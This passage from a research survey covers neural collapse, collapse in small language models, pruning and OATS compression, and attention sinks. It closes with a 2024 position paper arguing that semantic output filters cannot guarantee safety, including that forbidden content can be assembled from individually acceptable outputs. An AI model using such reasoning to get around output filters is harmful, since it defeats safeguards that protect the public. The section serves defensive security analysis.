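The theorem is about the best possible weights, and training may not find them. But in their experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, ordinary training did give tighter collapse in deeper networks. A more serious limitation concerns blocks with two linear layers, the usual design. For these, the weight-decay penalty no longer disappears with depth, and the proof works only if weight decay weakens as the network gets deeper. With constant weight decay, Súkeník and colleagues found a dataset for which the optimal solution does not approach collapse. The result also requires one correct label per input, which rules out ordinary language-model training.

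Other proofs apply to smaller networks. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) covers a three-layer network, and *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) covers shallow networks on data whose classes are especially easy to separate. None of this work yet proves that standard training of a standard classifier must end in collapse.

### Collapse and performance on new images

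In 2020 Papyan and colleagues listed better generalization among the benefits of neural collapse. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran objected that the evidence for collapse came mostly from training images. They trained several architectures on five datasets and measured the spread on test images as well. In many cases it shrank to almost nothing on the training images, but it never did on the test images.

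Full collapse on test images is a strict condition. Every new image would have to land exactly on the mean of its correct class, so the nearest-mean rule would make no mistakes. Hui and colleagues pointed out that their definition would require this even of a network trained on ten images. They also considered a weaker version, in which a test image may land on any class mean, even the wrong one, but neither version occurred.

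Han and colleagues had also examined test images, for networks trained with either loss. They reported that collapse "still visibly occurs" in several combinations, but much more slowly than on training images, and that the final spread was larger. The two groups mostly agree on the measurements, but Hui and colleagues reserve the word "collapse" for a spread that goes to zero, while Han and colleagues also use it for one that keeps shrinking. Han and colleagues left the connection between collapse and generalization open.

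Hui and colleagues varied the number of training images from 12,500 to 50,000. As the number increased, the spread fell on test images but rose on training images, so the networks that did better on new images had collapsed less on their training images. Hui and colleagues cautioned that they had compared the networks after a finite training time, and that with unlimited training they would expect the spread on training images to reach zero in every case.

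Their other experiment tested transfer, the reuse of a trained network for a new task. They trained a network to tell animals from objects, then trained it further to recognize eight individual classes such as cat and truck. The more the features had collapsed in the first stage, the lower the final accuracy. This makes sense because a network that maps every animal to the same point loses the information that distinguishes a cat from a horse. The test is a hard one for collapse, since the new task depends on differences that the old labels left out.

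*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* proves that collapse and good generalization occur together for well-separated data, and *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) still cites links to generalization and transfer as the reason collapse matters. But a network can have one without the other. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 with a penalty that prevented collapse still generalized. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) also suppressed collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, and its proposed measure of generalization worked with or without collapse.

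The 2025 paper suggests that collapse often accompanies generalization because it is one way to reach a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. If so, the curvature that Papyan measured before he studied neural collapse would be more closely tied to generalization than collapse itself. The experiment shows that networks can generalize without collapse, but because it covers only one architecture and one dataset, it doesn't show that generalization always requires flatness.

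## Work at Toronto: experiments on language models and a position on censoring them

### Neural collapse in language models

Papyan, Han and Donoho found neural collapse in image classifiers. The classes were equally common, nearly every image had one correct label, and training continued long after the classifiers stopped misclassifying the training images. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) pointed out that language models normally meet none of these conditions and also have far too many classes.

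They used TinyStories, a set of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using a vocabulary of about 1,500 English words. The dataset contains 29,233 different tokens. A simplex with that many corners needs 29,232 dimensions, but the features of the widest model in the study had 1,024 dimensions. The classes are also very uneven in size. A token occurs about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.

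Ambiguity is another obstacle. More than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three quarters of those cases. Identical texts produce identical features, so the feature for this phrase can't lie both at the mean for the comma and at the mean for some other token. The loss can't reach zero here either, because even a perfect model, which gives the comma a probability of 0.75, has an average cross-entropy of at least 0.56 at this point.

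Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, which is tiny for language models. They varied the width from 64 to 1,024, the depth from 1 to 12 layers, the number of passes through the data and the strength of weight decay. They also adapted the measures of collapse. To measure the spread within classes, they took every pair of tokens and computed

(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2*D*⁴),

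where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the features around the two class means and *D* is the distance between the means. Doubling the distance divides the result by 16, so the average mostly reflects pairs that the model has trouble telling apart. Since the means could not form a simplex, Wu and Papyan also checked how evenly they spread out over a sphere.

Larger models trained for longer came closer to collapse on most measures and also predicted new text better. To check whether size alone might explain both improvements, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in validation loss (the loss on held-out text) among these copies that a measure accounts for.

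| Measure | Trend with size and training | R² among the 21 copies | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread within classes | Falls sharply, more with width than depth | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means | Improves | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between means | Average overlap falls, but its variation rises | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Even spread over a sphere | Improves steadily | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
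| Weights aligned with means | No consistent trend | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Same degree of alignment for all tokens | Improves with width | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule | Mostly improves | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Five of the seven correlations pass the usual cutoff of 0.05. With seven tests, a stricter cutoff of about 0.007 is safer, and three pass it. The correlation for spread within classes isn't one of the three, although that spread tracked performance closely across models of different sizes, so some of the overall trend probably comes from size. Wu and Papyan suggest that collapse may contribute to generalization in its own right, but the evidence is a set of correlations in one small model after a single pass through the data.

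Hui and colleagues had found the opposite relationship in image classifiers. Both results can be right, because Hui and colleagues varied the amount of training data, while Wu and Papyan varied the model and the length of training.

Three other papers from the group study earlier layers. In work on residual alignment (2023), Jianing Li and Papyan found that an image's features move through a trained residual network in roughly equal steps along a straight line. Murdock Aubry, Haoming Meng, Anton Sugolov and Papyan (2025) described transformer block coupling, in which a language model's layers tend to act along similar directions for different tokens and at different depths. The coupling was stronger in models with better benchmark scores. Daniel Eftekhari and Papyan (2025) pushed features toward a bell-curve distribution during training and found that this improved generalization.

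### How far pruning falls short

Pruning methods are hard to judge because nobody knows how few weights a large network needs. Zhang and Papyan (2024), in *Sparsest Models Elude Pruning*, therefore chose a problem small enough to search for that minimum. Their four-layer networks took the two coordinates of a point as input and had to classify which arm of a straight-edged spiral it belonged to.

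The search first trained networks with different numbers of neurons in each layer, up to 16, and kept the smallest one that reached a target accuracy. It then tried patterns of zeros among that network's parameters, skipping any that differed only in the order of the neurons. For 95% accuracy, it found a network with 30 nonzero parameters, while the best of nine pruning methods needed 44. For 99.5% accuracy, the numbers were 45 and 61.

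The real gap may be larger, because Zhang and Papyan could check only 63,208 of about 266 million patterns for the higher target. They also noticed that even the winning networks had neurons they could remove with little effect.

Some of the waste in the pruned networks came from disconnected paths. If every weight leading out of a neuron is zero, the weights leading into it have no effect, but the pruning methods often kept them. The methods also did worse on wider networks, and they still fell short of the search when given the best width and the search's best starting weights. The search can't replace pruning, since it trains tens of thousands of networks to find one with 30 parameters, and no one can run it on a language model to measure the waste pruning leaves there.

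### Sparse plus low-rank compression

For large models, Zhang and Papyan (2024), in *OATS*, combined pruning with a low-rank matrix. A small example shows why this can help:

```
1  2  1  3       1  2  1  3       0  0  0  0
2  4  2  6   =   2  4  2  6   +   0  0  0  0
3  6  3  9       3  6  3  9       0  0  0  0
1  2  9  3       1  2  1  3       0  0  8  0
```

Every row of the middle matrix is a multiple of (1, 2, 1, 3), so we can store the matrix as eight numbers: that pattern and four multipliers. For the matrix on the right, we store one number and its position. These nine numbers and the position reproduce all 16 entries exactly, whereas pruning alone would have to delete seven entries to get down to nine.

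Real weight matrices don't split this neatly, so OATS approximates the split. It subtracts the current sparse part from the weight matrix and finds the best low-rank approximation to the rest. Then it subtracts that approximation from the weight matrix and keeps only the largest remaining entries in each row as the new sparse part. It repeats these two steps 80 times. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. To halve that number with 30% of the budget in the low-rank part, OATS would keep 5.9 million separate entries and 307 patterns, which with their multipliers take another 2.5 million numbers.

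A few features in large language models are far larger than the others, and errors in the weights that multiply them do the most damage. Zhang and Papyan ran 128 text samples through the model to measure the size of each input feature. They multiplied each column of the weight matrix by the size of its input before the split, and divided by it again afterward. When they compressed Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, by 40%, its perplexity (*e* raised to the average cross-entropy per token) was 11.50 with this scaling and 18.34 without it.

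They compared OATS with SparseGPT, Wanda and DSNoT, which also prune without retraining. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with five solved examples in each prompt.

| Model | Uncompressed | Best rival at 50% compression | OATS at 50% compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 Mini | 70.34% | 54.57% | 59.99% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 76.78% | 69.76% | 72.28% |
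| Llama-3 8B | 64.97% | 53.60% | 56.46% |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.63% | 72.76% | 74.79% |

OATS clearly beats its rivals here, but the compressed models are still a good deal worse than the originals. At 60% compression, OATS led by 5 to 6.4 points on the three models tested. At 30%, the lead was small, and on Llama-3 70B OATS scored lower than Wanda (78.47% against 79.15%), although Zhang and Papyan write that OATS did better at every compression rate.

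OATS also made the models faster. On a 32-core processor, Phi-3 Medium produced 4.03 tokens per second uncompressed, 7.16 when compressed by 50% with ordinary pruning, and 8.31 when compressed by the same amount with OATS. The low-rank part helps because it consists of two small matrices without scattered zeros, which a processor can multiply efficiently.

### Attention sinks

The low-rank part turned out to matter for another reason, which has to do with attention, the step in which a language model moves information between tokens. An attention head computes three lists of numbers from each token's feature: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Leaving out a scaling constant, token *i* gives token *j* the weight

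*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₗ),

where the sum runs over token *i* and all earlier tokens. The head's output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, and the model adds the result to the token's feature. If the inner products with three tokens are 4, 1 and 0, the first token gets about 94% of the weight.

The weights always add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. In practice, many tokens put most of their weight on one with little meaning, such as the first token in the text or a punctuation mark. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

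Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, proposed that sinks label groups of tokens. A run of later tokens first attends to the same sink ("catch"), so the attention head adds nearly the same vector to each of them ("tag"). The tokens then carry this vector to later layers, which can use it to distinguish the group from other tokens ("release").

In Phi-3 Medium, they found an attention head in layer 3 with two sinks. When they plotted its outputs, the tokens formed groups according to the sink they attended to, and these groups were still present in layer 17.

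They also constructed a minimal task that this mechanism solves. The model receives a list of numbers containing a separator and must return the average of the numbers after the separator. For 5, 9, separator, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 4. Each number *x* enters as the pair (*x*, −1), and the separator enters as (0, −100).

1. In the first layer, the pairs themselves serve as queries and keys. The inner product of the last token, 6, with the separator is 100. With the numbers it is at most 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, so practically all the weight goes to the separator. The same happens for 2 and 4.
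2. The separator's value is (0, 100). Adding it gives (2, 99), (4, 99) and (6, 99). The earlier numbers can't attend to a later token, and they become (5, 0) and (9, 0). The separator becomes (0, 0).
3. The second layer compares only the second coordinates. The last token divides its attention equally among the three tokens with 99 and averages their first coordinates, which gives 4.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the answer becomes exact for any list as the 100 grows without limit. In the abstract they wrote that tasks like averaging "necessitate" the mechanism, but their theorem does not rule out other solutions. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Attention Sinks*, they wrote more cautiously that the mechanism can solve the task and emerges through training.

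They used OATS to intervene in a real model. After they compressed Phi-3 Medium by half, a head in layer 2 kept its sinks, but the sinks vanished when they deleted the low-rank part of that layer's attention matrices. In a head in layer 36, Wanda and SparseGPT destroyed a sink that OATS preserved. The three compressed models had similar MMLU scores with no examples in the prompt, but the OATS model increasingly outscored the other two as the number of examples rose to five, and the SparseGPT model did not benefit from examples. We'd expect this if tags help a model keep the examples apart. But the methods also change the weights in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the lost sinks caused the lower scores.

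For the NeurIPS version they added probing experiments, which test whether a property can be read off a model's features. They found that the tags carry information about meaning, such as whether a statement is true, though a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that information. They also reported that in reasoning models the mechanism involves more heads and accounts for more of the variation in the features.

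The main rival explanation is that a sink acts as an off switch. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), Ran-Milo studied a task in which a model must average the earlier tokens if a trigger appears and output zero otherwise. Because the attention weights have to add up to 1, the model must put them somewhere harmless when there is no trigger, and Ran-Milo proved that this forces a sink to form. Experiments in *When Attention Sink Emerges* (2024) also point to the normalization, since models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when their attention weights did not have to add up to 1. Ruscio et al. (2025) propose a third explanation in *What Are You Sinking?*, that sinks are reference points for a stable coordinate system.

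The accounts differ most clearly on the sink's value vector. An off switch should add almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it, but a tag has to add something substantial. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both kinds exist, with the first token acting as a switch and later sinks as tags. Two other papers provide some independent support. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues found sinks that form in the middle layers and behave differently from the one at the first token. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a classifier that detects false statements relied most on sinks with large value vectors, which is hard to explain if sinks are only off switches.

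### The position on censorship

Papyan wrote *Position* (2024) with Glukhov, Shumailov, Yarin Gal and Nicolas Papernot. The paper argues that filters which judge a text by its meaning can't guarantee safety. It uses "censorship" for a check outside the model that compares the model's input or output with a set of permitted texts and replaces anything not in the set, for example with a refusal. Training the model itself to refuse doesn't count as censorship in this sense.

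One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given forbidden way. Language models can write programs, so no filter can classify all their outputs correctly. The five concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite. Their other main argument is that the meaning of an output depends on what its reader knows, which the filter has no access to. They prove that if a model can follow arbitrary instructions for rewriting its output, a filter that never lets forbidden content through must block everything. They also argue that a determined user can sometimes obtain forbidden content from outputs that are each acceptable.

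They therefore want developers to adopt methods from computer security, where engineers often have to contain threats they can't reliably detect. With access controls, a system would separate trusted from untrusted users and data sources, and limit the tools and data that untrusted input can reach. For the most dangerous information, they call for rules that a system can enforce.

There is still a good case for filters as one layer of defense. The proofs concern the worst case and don't show how often a filter fails in practice. Virus scanners can't be perfect either, but they stop many attacks. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues said in their 2023 preprint, *LLM Censorship*, that censorship is not a machine learning problem, but they granted that machine learning can make defenses harder to bypass. They also thought that suitable filters could make a system with access controls more useful.
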